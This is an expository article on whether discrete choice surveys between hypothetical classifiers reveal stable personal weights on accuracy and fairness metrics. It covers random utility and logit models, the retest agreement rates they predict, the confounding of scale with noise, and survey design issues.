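# Whether repeated choices between classifiers reveal stable weights on fairness metrics

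## What is being measured, and what "stable" would mean

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as job applicants into suitable and unsuitable, or defendants into high and low risk of reoffending. Developers judge a classifier by metrics, which are numbers that compare its predictions with what happened. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. A fairness metric compares how a classifier treats groups or similar individuals, for example how often it accepts qualified applicants from each of two groups. A change that improves one metric often worsens another, so someone has to decide how much each metric counts.

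One proposal is to ask the people the classifier will affect. In a survey, they see two hypothetical classifiers at a time and say which is better. A statistical model then estimates from their choices how much weight each person puts on each metric. Health and environmental economists have long used such surveys, which they call choice experiments. The weights are useful to a developer or regulator only if they still hold after the survey ends. *Stability of Willingness to Pay* (van der Pol, Watson and Boyers, 2024) discusses the "shelf life" of preference estimates, a concept that also applies to weights on fairness metrics.

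### The metrics and how they conflict

Suppose an employer tests a classifier on 400 past applicants, 200 from each of two groups, and knows from later records who was qualified. Half of group 1 and a quarter of group 2 were qualified.

| | Group 1: accepted | Group 1: rejected | Group 2: accepted | Group 2: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 94 | 6 | 41 | 9 |
| Not qualified | 10 | 90 | 15 | 135 |

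The usual metrics are all fractions of these counts.

| Metric | Definition | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ all applicants | 92% | 88% |
| True positive rate | qualified and accepted ÷ all qualified | 94% | 82% |
| False positive rate | unqualified and accepted ÷ all unqualified | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | qualified and accepted ÷ all accepted | 90% | 73% |
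| Selection rate | accepted ÷ all applicants | 52% | 28% |

Over both groups together the classifier gets 360 of 400 cases right, an accuracy of 90%.

The gap in true positive rates is 94 minus 82, or 12 percentage points. It measures how far the classifier falls short of equal opportunity, which requires that qualified people have the same chance of acceptance whatever their group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines this criterion and a stricter one, equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates. This classifier does have equal false positive rates.

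As a metric, disparate impact is only one group's selection rate divided by the other's, here 28 ÷ 52, or about 0.54. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues took the ratio and its customary threshold of 0.8 from the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines (*Certifying and removing disparate impact*, 2014). In law, agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, but smaller differences may also count, according to the text of the rule reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022). Feldman and colleagues also note that an employer can defend a disparity by business necessity.

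*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that it matters whether a metric uses the difference between two groups' true positive rates or their ratio. Rates of 94% and 82% differ by 12 points, as do rates of 24% and 12%, but their ratios are 0.87 and 0.50. Researchers have not settled on one form. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) subtracts one true positive rate from the other, while Yokota and Nakao (2025) divided them in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, a survey on job-matching classifiers. A weight on the difference is not comparable to a weight on the ratio.

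A developer cannot make all of these numbers ideal at once. Suppose the employer adjusts the classifier so that it accepts 47 of the 50 qualified applicants in group 2 instead of 41, and nothing else changes. (In practice, a lower bar usually lets in more unqualified applicants too.) The gap in true positive rates disappears, but precision is still 76% in group 2 against 90% in group 1, and disparate impact is still only 0.60. To raise group 2's selection rate to 52%, the classifier would have to accept 104 people from that group. Only 50 of its members are qualified, so at least 54 of those accepted would be unqualified, and the false positive rate would be at least 36%. Even a classifier that made no errors would have a disparate impact of 0.50 here, because it would accept 100 people from group 1 and 50 from group 2.

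Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a general constraint behind such conflicts. If p is the share of a group that is qualified, then within that group

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate.

When p differs between two groups and their precision is equal but imperfect, at least one of the other two rates must differ. Her example was COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, answered that high-risk scores were about equally precise for both groups. Both findings were correct. Because 51% of black and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, equal precision made some difference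 in error rates unavoidable.

There is also a trade-off between performance and fairness. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) worked out the best combinations of the two that any decision rule can reach. These combinations form a frontier whose position depends on the population, the benefits and harms of each decision, and the fairness score, not on the algorithm's technical design. Better engineering can bring a classifier up to the frontier, but choosing a point on it requires a value judgment.

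### Asking people to choose

At present, specialists mostly choose which fairness metrics to use. Developers need a target to train towards, and auditors need grounds for reporting one disparity rather than another. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) report in *I think this is fair* that AI experts usually pick the features to protect, the metrics and the thresholds, drawing on a literature with 109 fairness metrics, more than 20 of them widely used. In interviews for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), some teams reported explicit fairness metrics and others reported none. Hiranandani (2021), in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, found "scant formal guidance" on choosing a metric and suggested asking ethicists or other decision makers. Researchers on participation, including Luo and colleagues, want the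 people affected by the classifiers to have a say.

Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, use comparisons rather than asking people for their weights directly, because people are often inaccurate when they state absolute preferences. People who rate each criterion separately can also call all of them important, so *Strengthening the evidence-base of integrated care for people with multi-morbidity in Europe*, a health-care project, used methods that force trade-offs, including a choice experiment.

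Asking people directly how much each feature matters can give very different weights from inferring them from their choices. Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, had 459 Dutch adults with diabetes weigh seven features of glucose monitors both ways. The most important feature came out 1.4 times as important as the least when patients ranked the features and gave them points, and 14.9 times as important when they chose between devices. The patients found the choices easier. Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance*, also found that choices spread the weights further apart, this time among 307 lung cancer patients. Survival came first under both methods, but each patient's two rankings agreed only moderately. Neither study had an outside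 standard for the true weights, so the wider spread doesn't prove that choices measure them better. Luo and colleagues warn that indirect methods may distort what people want, and they let 26 people without AI expertise pick metrics and thresholds themselves.

### Utility, weights and three classifiers

To get from choices to weights, a researcher needs a rule that connects them. The usual rule gives each classifier a utility, a single number for how good a person finds it, and makes that number a weighted sum of metrics. Take a person who values accuracy and dislikes a gap in true positive rates:

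utility = 0.10 × accuracy − 0.20 × gap,

with accuracy in per cent and the gap in percentage points. The two coefficients are this person's weights. Three classifiers are on offer, and A has the accuracy and the gap of the employer's classifier.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Gap | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 12 | 9.0 − 2.4 = 6.6 |
| B | 84 | 7 | 8.4 − 1.4 = 7.0 |
| C | 84 | 2 | 8.4 − 0.4 = 8.0 |

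The trade-off ratio is one weight divided by the other, 0.20 ÷ 0.10 = 2. This person would give up to two points of accuracy to narrow the gap by one point. Going from A to B lowers accuracy by six points, worth 0.6, and narrows the gap by five points, worth 1.0, so B scores 0.4 higher. C matches B's accuracy and has a smaller gap, so anyone who prefers a smaller gap will rank it above B.

The researcher sees only the choices and has to infer the weights from them. If the person picks B over A, then five points of gap matter more to them than six points of accuracy, so the ratio must be above 6/5, or 1.2. Pairs with other numbers give other bounds, and a well-chosen set of pairs narrows the range. A choice of C over B adds almost nothing, since any positive ratio would lead to it. Rankings also can't reveal the absolute size of the weights, because multiplying both by ten leaves A, B and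 C in the same order. Metric elicitation, the family of algorithms that includes Hiranandani and colleagues' method, therefore recovers the ratios between weights but not their magnitude.

People choose less consistently than a formula would, so a random utility model adds a random term, called choice noise, to the weighted sum. In the most common version, the logit model, B has about a 60% chance of being chosen over A when its weighted sum is 0.4 higher.

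### Four meanings of "stable"

If the same person retakes the survey a month later, "stable" could refer to the answers, the choice probabilities, the trade-off ratios, or the classifier that wins in the end.

Identical answers are the easiest sign of stability to check, but they are a poor guide to the weights. Answers can change because of choice noise alone. For example, someone with a steady 60% chance of choosing B will often pick B one month and A the next. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two patients should get a kidney. They make the related point that a person who is indifferent between two patients may pick different ones on different days and still follow a consistent strategy. Matching answers also don't show that the weights have stayed the same. If the weight on the gap fell by half, C would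 still be better than B, and the person could easily choose it both times.

A random utility model with fixed weights and a fixed amount of noise predicts stable choice probabilities. A probability can't be estimated from a single answer, so the researcher must either repeat a pair many times or pool answers from many people, which gives only an average. The weights can also change without affecting the choice probability for one pair. With weights of 0.15 and 0.26, B's advantage over A is still exactly 0.4, although the ratio of the weights has dropped from 2 to about 1.7. The change would show up in choices between A and C, where the probability of choosing C rises from about 80% to 85%.

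Trade-off ratios can stay the same while choice probabilities change. If both weights double, to 0.20 and 0.40, the person would still give up two points of accuracy to reduce the gap by one point, but the probability of choosing B over A rises from 60% to 69%. Answering more carefully would have this effect. The scale is the common factor that multiplies all the weights, and it shrinks as choices become noisier.

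An organisation that just needs to pick a classifier may care only about which one wins. Between A and B, any weight ratio above 1.2 favours B, so a fall from 2 to 1.3 makes no difference, while a fall to 1.1 reverses the decision. If C is also on the shortlist, it wins at any ratio above 0.6, so neither fall changes the choice. Stability in this sense depends on the shortlist as much as on the person. A developer with a fixed shortlist could tolerate a good deal of drift in the weights, but the same drift would be a problem for a researcher who publishes weights for others to apply to new classifiers.

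### Repeated choices and replicated pairs

Most surveys of this kind ask each person for many choices, but these may not include a replicated pair, meaning the same two classifiers shown to the same person more than once. In Yokota and Nakao's survey, each participant made twenty choices, each between a different pair of classifiers, so there is no second answer to any question to compare with the first.

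Suppose the person prefers B to A in question 3, which puts the ratio above 1.2. In question 17, the same person prefers a classifier with accuracy 88 and a gap of 10 to one with accuracy 84 and a gap of 6, which puts the ratio below 1. The ratio may have dropped between the two questions, noise may have decided one of the answers, or the person may have cared about something outside the weighted sum. The standard estimate cannot distinguish these explanations because it fits one set of weights to all twenty choices, which assumes that the weights stayed fixed. Choices between different pairs can show how well one set of weights describes a person's answers during a single sitting, but not whether those weights would still describe their answers a week later.

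The delay between a replicated pair's appearances limits what the pair can show. *Applying discrete choice modelling in a priority setting*, a study of preferences for primary care, put the same comparison at the beginning and end of one questionnaire, which can catch careless answering but not a change of mind overnight. Boerstler and colleagues spread up to ten sessions over two weeks and mixed six replicated pairs in with the other scenarios of each session, swapping left and right and reordering the features to make the repetition less likely to be noticed. They also used the pairs that did not recur, by fitting a separate model to each session and comparing the models' predictions for every possible pair. Different pairs can thus provide evidence about whether a person's weights last, provided the person returns for another session.

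## What random utility theory predicts when the same choice is asked twice

In a random utility model, noise alone can reverse a person's answer on a retest, even when their weights are fixed. Researchers therefore need to compare the reversal rate they observe with the rate the model predicts, rather than expect perfect consistency.

### From fluctuating judgements to the logit formula

The model began in psychology. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that the same observer, comparing the same two objects on successive occasions, does not always give the same verdict. His objects included lifted weights and samples of handwriting. He supposed that a sample makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it, that these impressions scatter around a most common value in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and that the observer picks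 whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. Samples of similar quality will then often swap places, and very unequal ones rarely will. His law turns the frequency of each verdict into a distance:

S₁ − S₂ = x × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

In the equation S₁ − S₂ = x√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂), S₁ and S₂ are the most common impressions of the two samples, σ₁ and σ₂ measure how widely the impressions scatter, and r is the correlation between their fluctuations. The value of x comes from a table of the normal distribution and is 0.25 if the observer prefers sample 1 on 60% of occasions and 0.84 if on 80%. In the simplest case, with equal scatter and no correlation, the square root is 1.41σ. A sample preferred 60% of the time is then 0.36σ better than the other, and one preferred 80% of the time is 1.19σ better.

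Thurstone intended the law for a single observer who judges each pair many times. He extended it to groups in which each judge sees each pair once, but he regarded this as an extra assumption, safe only if the group is not split by prejudices for or against particular features of the samples. People who disagree about fairness metrics could easily be split in this way.

In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce instead made an assumption about the choice probabilities themselves, that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, explains that each option then has a positive value v, and that a person chooses B over A with probability v(B) ÷ (v(A) + v(B)). Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, brought both lines of work into economics and proved that every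 set of probabilities of Luce's kind can be produced by some random utility model. McFadden then showed that if the random terms in such a model are independent and share one distribution, it must be the extreme-value distribution, in which a random term falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)).

The logit formula follows in a few steps. Write V(A) and V(B) for the weighted sums of metrics, which are 6.6 and 7.0 in the running example, and d for the difference V(B) − V(A), which is 0.4. With random terms ε(A) and ε(B), the person chooses B when

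V(B) + ε(B) > V(A) + ε(A), that is, when ε(A) < ε(B) + d.

Suppose that ε(B) happens to equal x. Then B wins with probability exp(−exp(−(x + d))). To get the overall probability, average this over all values of x, giving each value its density, exp(−x) × exp(−exp(−x)):

P(B over A) = ∫ exp(−x) × exp(−exp(−x) × (1 + exp(−d))) dx.

Substituting t = exp(−x) turns this into the integral of exp(−t(1 + exp(−d))) from zero to infinity, so

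P(B over A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d)).

For d = 0.4 the result is 0.60. It is also Luce's formula, with v equal to exp(V).

The choice probabilities depend only on the difference between V(A) and V(B), so adding five to both leaves them unchanged. Anything the two classifiers have in common therefore cancels. If both have the same precision, the choice reveals nothing about the weight on precision, and a person's general opinion of automated hiring has no effect either. Thurstone gave the example of someone in a generous mood who sees more merit than usual in both handwriting samples. If the mood raises both impressions equally, it can't change which sample the person prefers. Likewise, a better mood at the retest doesn't change the predicted choice probabilities if it raises the person's impressions of both classifiers equally.

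Choices between pairs cannot confirm that the noise has exactly this distribution. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) showed that other distributions also reproduce Luce's probabilities for pairs, but only the extreme-value form does so when people choose among three options. Normal noise with the same spread gives probabilities of 59% for B over A and 78% for C over A, compared with 60% and 80% under the logit model. Few surveys could detect a difference that small.

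Luce's assumption has a weakness when there are more than two options. McFadden gives the example of a person who is indifferent between a pony and a bicycle and is then offered a second bicycle in another colour. If all the odds stay even, the probability of choosing the pony drops from a half to a third, even though the new bicycle gives nobody a reason to give up the pony. Surveys that show two classifiers at a time avoid this problem, but it would return if a developer used the estimated weights to predict choices from a shortlist containing two nearly identical classifiers.

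### How often a fixed utility gives the same answer twice

Suppose a person sees A and B twice. Their weights are the same both times, but each answer comes with fresh noise, independent of the noise in the other. If p is the probability of choosing B, they choose B both times with probability p × p, and A both times with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). The expected agreement rate is the sum:

agreement rate = p² + (1 − p)².

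For A against B, the probability p of choosing A is 0.60, and the agreement rate is 0.36 + 0.16, or 52%. For A against C, p is 0.80 and the agreement rate is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. In the logit model, the utility difference between the two classifiers determines both p and the agreement rate.

| Utility difference | Chance of choosing the better classifier | Expected agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
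| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |
| 4 | 98% | 96% |

Agreement rises slowly at first as the preference gets stronger. The formula can also be written as ½ + 2(p − ½)², so a mild preference adds almost nothing to the 50% that coin tosses would produce.

Disagreement between repeated answers does not by itself refute a fixed utility. If a person sees six pairs twice and chooses their favourite in each pair 80% of the time, they have only about a 10% chance of giving the same answer both times on all six. But fixed weights with independent noise can't produce an expected agreement rate below 50%, so a rate well below that, over enough pairs, would be evidence that something had changed.

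If a person's choice probability moves from p in the first session to q in the second, the expected agreement rate is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For example, if the probability of choosing C over A falls from 80% to 60%, expected agreement is 56%, compared with 68% if the probability had stayed at 80%. Detecting that difference would take many replicated pairs. If p is exactly one half, the rate is 50% whatever q is, so agreement on a pair that the person finds evenly balanced in the first session can't be used to detect a later change in the weights.

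Agreement rates also depend on which pairs the researcher repeats. With the same weights throughout, the person in the example has an expected rate of 52% on A and B, 61% on B and C, and 68% on A and C. A survey that repeated only lopsided pairs would make the same person look very reliable. Agreement rates are also not comparable with response stability, the share of answers that match a person's more frequent answer when they see one pair many times. On A and C, response stability would be about 80%, compared with an agreement rate of 68%.

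All of this assumes that the second answer is independent of the first. People may instead remember what they said and repeat it. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, allows for any degree of correlation between repeated answers, from a fresh decision each time to a copy of the first one. With a correlation of c between the two answers, the expected agreement rate becomes

1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − c).

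A correlation of 0.5 between the two answers would raise agreement on A and B from 52% to 76% without making the preference stronger. Copied answers also provide less information. In one of Si's simulations, 100 artificial subjects each answered ten randomly drawn questions about three options. The test detected a moderate departure from the model 76% of the time when repeated answers were independent and 59% of the time when they were copies. High agreement within a single sitting may therefore reflect memory more than the strength of a preference.

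### Weights and noise on one scale

The logit formula fixes the amount of noise by convention. Multiplying both random terms by a number s lets the noise vary, and the probability of choosing B over A becomes 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d/s)). Because d is a weighted sum of metric differences, the weights and s affect this probability only through the weights divided by s. Weights of 0.10 and 0.20 with s = 1 give the same choice probabilities as weights of 0.20 and 0.40 with s = 2. Doubling every weight therefore has the same effect as halving the noise, and no number of choices can distinguish the two. Thurstone had the same problem and used the scatter of one chosen specimen as his unit of measurement.

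Suppose a second person's estimated weights are 0.20 on accuracy and 0.40 on the gap, twice those of the person in the example. The second person may care twice as much about both metrics, or may care the same amount as the first person and answer with half the noise. In either case, they choose C over A 94% of the time, with an expected agreement rate of 89%, compared with 80% and 68% for the first person. Both people have the same trade-off ratio, so a developer can't use the difference in their agreement rates to infer which classifier either of them would want.

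The same problem arises between two sessions with one person. If the person is tired in the second session and the noise in their choices doubles, their estimated weights will fall by half, to 0.05 and 0.10. The probability of choosing C over A drops from 80% to 67%, and expected agreement between the sessions drops from 68% to 60%. A researcher who compared the raw weights would report that the person cared half as much about both fairness and accuracy, even though the trade-off ratio had not changed. Comparisons between people or sessions should therefore use ratios of weights, or a likelihood ratio test that lets the scale differ.

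When raw weights are averaged across people, a change in one person's noise can change which classifier wins. Suppose the person with weights of 0.10 and 0.20 is averaged with a second person who cares more about accuracy and has weights of 0.40 and 0.20, a ratio of 0.5. Their average weights are 0.25 and 0.20, a ratio of 0.8, which favours A because B needs a ratio above 1.2. If the second person answers with four times as much noise, their ratio is still 0.5, but their estimated weights shrink to 0.10 and 0.05. The averages become 0.10 and 0.125, the ratio rises to 1.25, and B wins. This happens because answering more consistently makes a person's estimated weights larger, so they count for more in the average.

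### Rival accounts of the random part

The agreement formula depends on a particular account of why choices vary. Researchers can use the logit model without committing to any account, because most of their data do not require one. McFadden points out that one person drawing a new utility function before each choice is formally equivalent to a researcher randomly sampling people with different but fixed utility functions and asking each of them once. If 60% of answers favour B, everyone may choose B with probability 0.60, or 60% of people may always choose B while the other 40% always choose A.

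Asking about the same pair twice distinguishes these two cases. If people's tastes are fixed and the random term stands only for what the analyst does not know about them, everyone should give the same answer twice, so agreement should be 100%. If each person draws fresh noise for each answer, agreement should be 52%. Economists have good reason to like the assumption of fixed tastes, which fits the traditional picture of a consumer who always maximises the same utility function. Recalling in Access Magazine how he developed the method, McFadden described choice probabilities as the result of a distribution of tastes among people facing different prices and attributes.

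A third possibility is that the weights fluctuate. Perhaps a person sometimes thinks mainly of rejected applicants and sometimes of the employer's mistakes. Suppose that, before each choice, they draw a trade-off ratio of 2 with probability 60%, 1 with probability 20% and 0.5 with probability 20%. They choose B over A when the ratio is above 1.2, which happens 60% of the time, and C over A when it is above 0.6, which happens 80% of the time. These probabilities and the resulting agreement rates of 52% and 68% are the same as in the logit example. Repeating those two pairs any number of times would therefore not show whether the person had fixed weights with new noise in each choice or weights that changed from one question to the next.

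The pair B and C distinguishes fluctuating weights from the logit model. B is a dominated option, worse than C on one metric and better on none, so a person with fluctuating weights never chooses it as long as they dislike gaps at all. In the logit model, the utility difference of 1.0 gives B a 27% chance of being chosen, so a person asked twice gives different answers 39% of the time.

In a simple lapse model, people know what they prefer but pick the wrong option at a constant rate, perhaps because they misread a number or press the wrong key. If they err on 10% of questions, the expected agreement between their first and second answers is 0.90² + 0.10², or 82%, whether the two classifiers are close or one is clearly better. They would also choose a dominated classifier 10% of the time.

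| Source of the variation | Agreement on A and B | Agreement on A and C | Agreement on B and C | B chosen over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tastes the analyst does not know | 100% | 100% | 100% | never |
| Fresh noise for each answer (logit) | 52% | 68% | 61% | 27% |
| Fresh weights for each answer | 52% | 68% | 100% | never |
| Lapses on 10% of questions | 82% | 82% | 82% | 10% |

It is hard to believe that people will choose B over C more than a quarter of the time when both have the same accuracy and one gap is visibly smaller. Davidson and Marschak (1958) recognized this difficulty in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*. Their theory required every choice probability to lie strictly between 0 and 1, but they expected people always to prefer more money to less, and always to prefer a bundle that contains more of one good and no less of another. Such preferences, which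 they called absolute, break the link between choice probabilities and utility differences. A person will always take six cents over five, and a large sum over nothing. Since both probabilities are 1, a theory that infers utility differences from choice probabilities would imply that the extra cent is worth as much as the large sum. Davidson and Marschak had no solution, and designed their own experiment to avoid such comparisons.

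A researcher who wants to know where the randomness comes from should instead include a few dominated pairs. A classifier D with an accuracy of 90% and a gap of 10 points has a utility of 9.0 − 2.0 = 7.0, the same as B's, so the logit model predicts that D and B lose to C equally often. But choosing between D and C requires trading six points of accuracy against eight points of gap, whereas C dominates B. If people reverse themselves on D and C but almost never on B and C, the noise cannot depend on the utility difference alone.

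That result could still mean either that weights fluctuate or that people have fixed weights and find trade-offs harder than dominated pairs. Si gives the example of someone buying a laptop, who can easily choose between two colours of the same model but struggles when the brand, operating system, speed and storage all differ. Models of comparison difficulty capture this by dividing the utility difference by a number specific to the pair, so the same difference produces less consistent answers when the pair is harder to compare. Dominated pairs are easy to compare, so the prediction for B and C is close to that of fluctuating weights.

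Several sources of randomness may operate at once. McFadden describes a model with both varying weights and separate noise. If all the variation is normal and independent, the variance of the utility difference between two classifiers is twice the variance of the separate noise, plus, for each metric, the squared difference on that metric times the variance of its weight. Varying weights therefore matter most when the classifiers' metric values differ widely, and reversals between nearly identical classifiers come mostly from the separate noise. Because normally distributed weights have no lower limit, a weight can occasionally take the wrong sign, which could let a dominated classifier win.

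One classifier in a pair dominates the other only if people agree about which direction is better. Most people would probably count a smaller gap in true positive rates as an improvement, but someone who believes that an employer should ignore group differences may put no weight on it. That person would be indifferent between B and C, so a reversal would not be a sign of carelessness. A safer test pair would have two classifiers with the same gaps between groups, one of which accepts more qualified applicants and fewer unqualified ones in both groups.

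### Tests of the noise assumption

Two recent papers tested parts of random utility theory, though neither used classifiers. Méango (2025), in *Is the Distribution of Resolvable Uncertainty Type I Extreme Value?*, examined the distribution that turns a utility difference into a logit probability. The data came from surveys that asked people to state the percentage chance that they would choose an option, rather than make a single choice. Such answers let people express uncertainty about details that the question omits but that they would know when making a real decision. Researchers usually assume that this uncertainty follows the extreme-value distribution.

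The test uses the amount of money that would make a person switch from one option to another. If the usual assumption holds and utility is linear, each person's uncertainty about this amount follows a logistic distribution, which is fully determined by its centre and width. In any logistic distribution, the 90th percentile is exactly twice as far from the median as the 75th percentile is. A survey can estimate these distances by varying the salary or cost in the scenarios and measuring how the stated chances change. Méango estimated them at the 10th, 25th, 75th and 90th percentiles, rescaled each by the factor that the logistic distribution implies, and checked whether the rescaled distances had the same distribution across people.

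The test rejected the extreme-value form for the uncertainty at the 1% level in all four data sets. The samples were 247 students at New York University choosing between jobs, 587 students at elite universities in Côte d'Ivoire choosing between public and private employment, 1,861 US residents considering a move, and about 1,500 students at Arizona State University deciding whether to enrol during the COVID-19 pandemic. A weaker assumption, that the uncertainty is symmetric, was rejected in every sample except the New York one. The jobs in that survey had no labels and differed only in the attributes shown, whereas the other surveys had labelled options, such as staying at home or not going to college. Hypothetical classifiers called A and B resemble the unlabelled jobs, so symmetry may be a reasonable assumption for them.

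Under the conventional method, students in the New York sample appeared to differ widely in how much pay they would give up for shorter hours or the option of part-time work, and some appeared to dislike what others wanted. Méango's less restrictive method put the value of the part-time option between 0% and 12% of earnings for most people, and the value of an extra working hour between −2% and 0%. A wrong assumption about noise may therefore make people's trade-off ratios look more varied than they are, and this could account for some of the apparent disagreement about fairness metrics.

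The test provides only limited evidence about retests. It rejects the combination of linear utility and extreme-value uncertainty, so either assumption could be wrong. It also concerns the doubts people express in one answer, not the variation between repeated answers. The formula p² + (1 − p)² requires only a constant p and independent answers, so it holds even if the extreme-value assumption is wrong. That error would affect the calculation of p from the estimated weights. A researcher who doubts the logit form can avoid this calculation by estimating p directly from many repetitions of the same pair.

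Si's paper tests a different assumption, that each option has a single utility and the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on their two utilities. Logit and normal noise both satisfy it. Under this assumption, if people choose X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, they must choose X over Z at least as often as the larger of those two shares. The logit probabilities for the three classifiers satisfy this rule: 60% for B over A, 73% for C over B and 80% for C over A. The fluctuating weights described above break it, because people choose C over B every time but C over A only 80% of the time.

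Pooled data often break it too. In an experiment by John Clithero, 31 people chose once between every possible pair of 17 snacks. They chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, so they should have chosen KitKat over Fruit Snacks at least 84% of the time. They did so only 61% of the time. This could be because chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. Or each person could be perfectly consistent, if some always prefer chocolate to fruit, others always prefer fruit, and most prefer KitKat to M&M's.

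Si worked out which sets of pooled choice shares could be averages over people who each satisfy the single-utility assumption, with any number of types of people. If all 31 people counted as one typical chooser, 42% of the 680 possible trios of snacks and 99% of groups of five were inconsistent with the assumption. Once people could differ in their preferences, no violations remained. In a second data set, people judged which of two distorted images looked more like an original, with 40 answers for each of 4,800 pairs. Allowing preferences to differ reduced the violations there from 30% to 0.1% of trios and from 93% to 0.7% of groups of five.

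A model that allows any mixture of people might fit simply because it rules out very little. To check this, Si calculated how much of all conceivable choice data each model could explain. For five options, differences between people could explain 4.8%, and comparison difficulty in its loosest form could explain 11.7%. Yet comparison difficulty could not explain the choices in 26% of the actual groups of five snacks, while differences between people could explain them all. Differences between people are therefore the better explanation for these data. But this does not show that every snack was equally easy to compare, and with 31 people the shares are imprecise.

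Pooled shares also can't reveal whether one person's weights change. By McFadden's equivalence, a population with different fixed weights and a single person who redraws their weights before each question can produce identical shares. Researchers have to ask the same people again to distinguish the two. Clithero's experiment did this by asking people whether they preferred each snack to a 3 Musketeers bar, ten times per snack. Si found that 26 of the 31 people gave the same answer all ten times for Fruit Snacks and did so for M&M's too. If everyone had drawn fresh, independent noise around equally strong preferences, they would have needed about a 99% chance of picking their favourite each time, which corresponds to a utility difference of about 4.7. Memory could explain some of this consistency, and people know their taste in sweets better than their views on true positive rates, so agreement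 on classifiers may well be lower. Among those 26 people, nine always preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, and six had exactly the opposite order. Much of the 58% share for M&M's over Fruit Snacks may therefore come from people who hardly waver, even though the share looks like a mild preference.

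## Building comparisons from which weights can be recovered

Researchers can estimate a trade-off ratio only from pairs in which people must give up some of one metric to gain some of another. Survey designers therefore have to decide what to show about each classifier, which metrics to vary, how far apart to set the two options in a pair, and how many pairs to include. A mistake in any of these can produce weights that seem to reflect respondents' opinions but result from the survey's design.

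### Metric values, confusion matrices or individual cases

The simplest format is to state each classifier's metric values. In *Informing a target product profile for rapid tests*, African health workers chose between hypothetical tests, a kind of classifier, to identify pregnant women with high levels of the hepatitis B virus. The researchers described each test by its price, speed, sensitivity (the true positive rate) and specificity (100% minus the false positive rate). Health workers probably know these terms, but many job applicants would not.

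A second format is the confusion matrix, a table of correct and incorrect decisions like the one for the employer's 400 applicants. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, were the first to try metric elicitation on real people. They used confusion matrices for cancer classifiers, drawn as flow charts and bar charts and scaled to 100 patients. Their program used the earlier answers to choose each new set of pairs. It started from the full range of possible weights and halved the range after every four comparisons, so it needed at most twenty comparisons to reach the target of 0.05. All ten participants put more weight on catching cancers than on clearing healthy patients. The estimated weights predicted between 73% and 100% of each person's answers to fifteen further pairs. However, Ali and colleagues had no baseline, and they picked those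 pairs at random, so many may have been easy enough for almost any weights to predict.

The interviews afterwards support the method more strongly. Every participant could say which kind of error was worse, but nobody could say with full confidence how much worse. They found it easier to compare two confusion matrices than to put a number on how bad each error was, though they also wanted to see true positive rates alongside the counts. A survey on fairness would need a matrix for each group, so with two groups each classifier would come with eight counts instead of four.

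The third format shows individual cases. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) showed crowdworkers the race, gender and true outcome of ten people, along with the predictions of two invented algorithms, and asked which algorithm was more discriminatory. Participants need no statistical vocabulary, but ten cases give only coarse metrics. If an employer hired five of ten applicants, each one that a classifier misses lowers the true positive rate by 20 percentage points, so the cases cannot show a gap of 12 points between groups. The researcher also computes the metrics afterwards, and participants may not have had them in mind. Some of Srivastava and colleagues' participants wanted to know more about the people, such as their age and education. The format may also change what people judge to be fair.

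### Metrics that cannot vary freely

Once the share of qualified people in a group is fixed, the group's confusion matrix has only two free numbers. The true positive rate and the false positive rate together determine accuracy, precision and the selection rate, so a survey that varies all five metrics independently will describe classifiers that cannot exist.

Under Chouldechova's identity, precision, the true positive rate and the share of qualified people together determine the false positive rate, so a description that lists any other false positive rate is impossible. In the employer's group 2, a quarter of applicants are qualified. If the true positive rate is 80% and precision is 90%, the false positive rate must be 1/3 × 1/9 × 80%, or about 3%, so a description could not list it as 10%. In group 1, where half are qualified, the same two figures imply a false positive rate of about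 9%. A description that is possible for one group can therefore be impossible for the other.

Health researchers have a similar problem with survival and remission, because time in remission is also survival time. For a survey of leukaemia patients described in *Challenges in Conducting Quantitative Patient-Centered Benefit-Risk Assessments*, Ashaye, Thomas and colleagues (2026) allowed only treatments with survival longer than remission, and drew both on one timeline so that patients would not count the same months twice. Hiranandani and colleagues went further for classifiers, using an algorithm that limits the questions to error rates some classifier could achieve on the available data.

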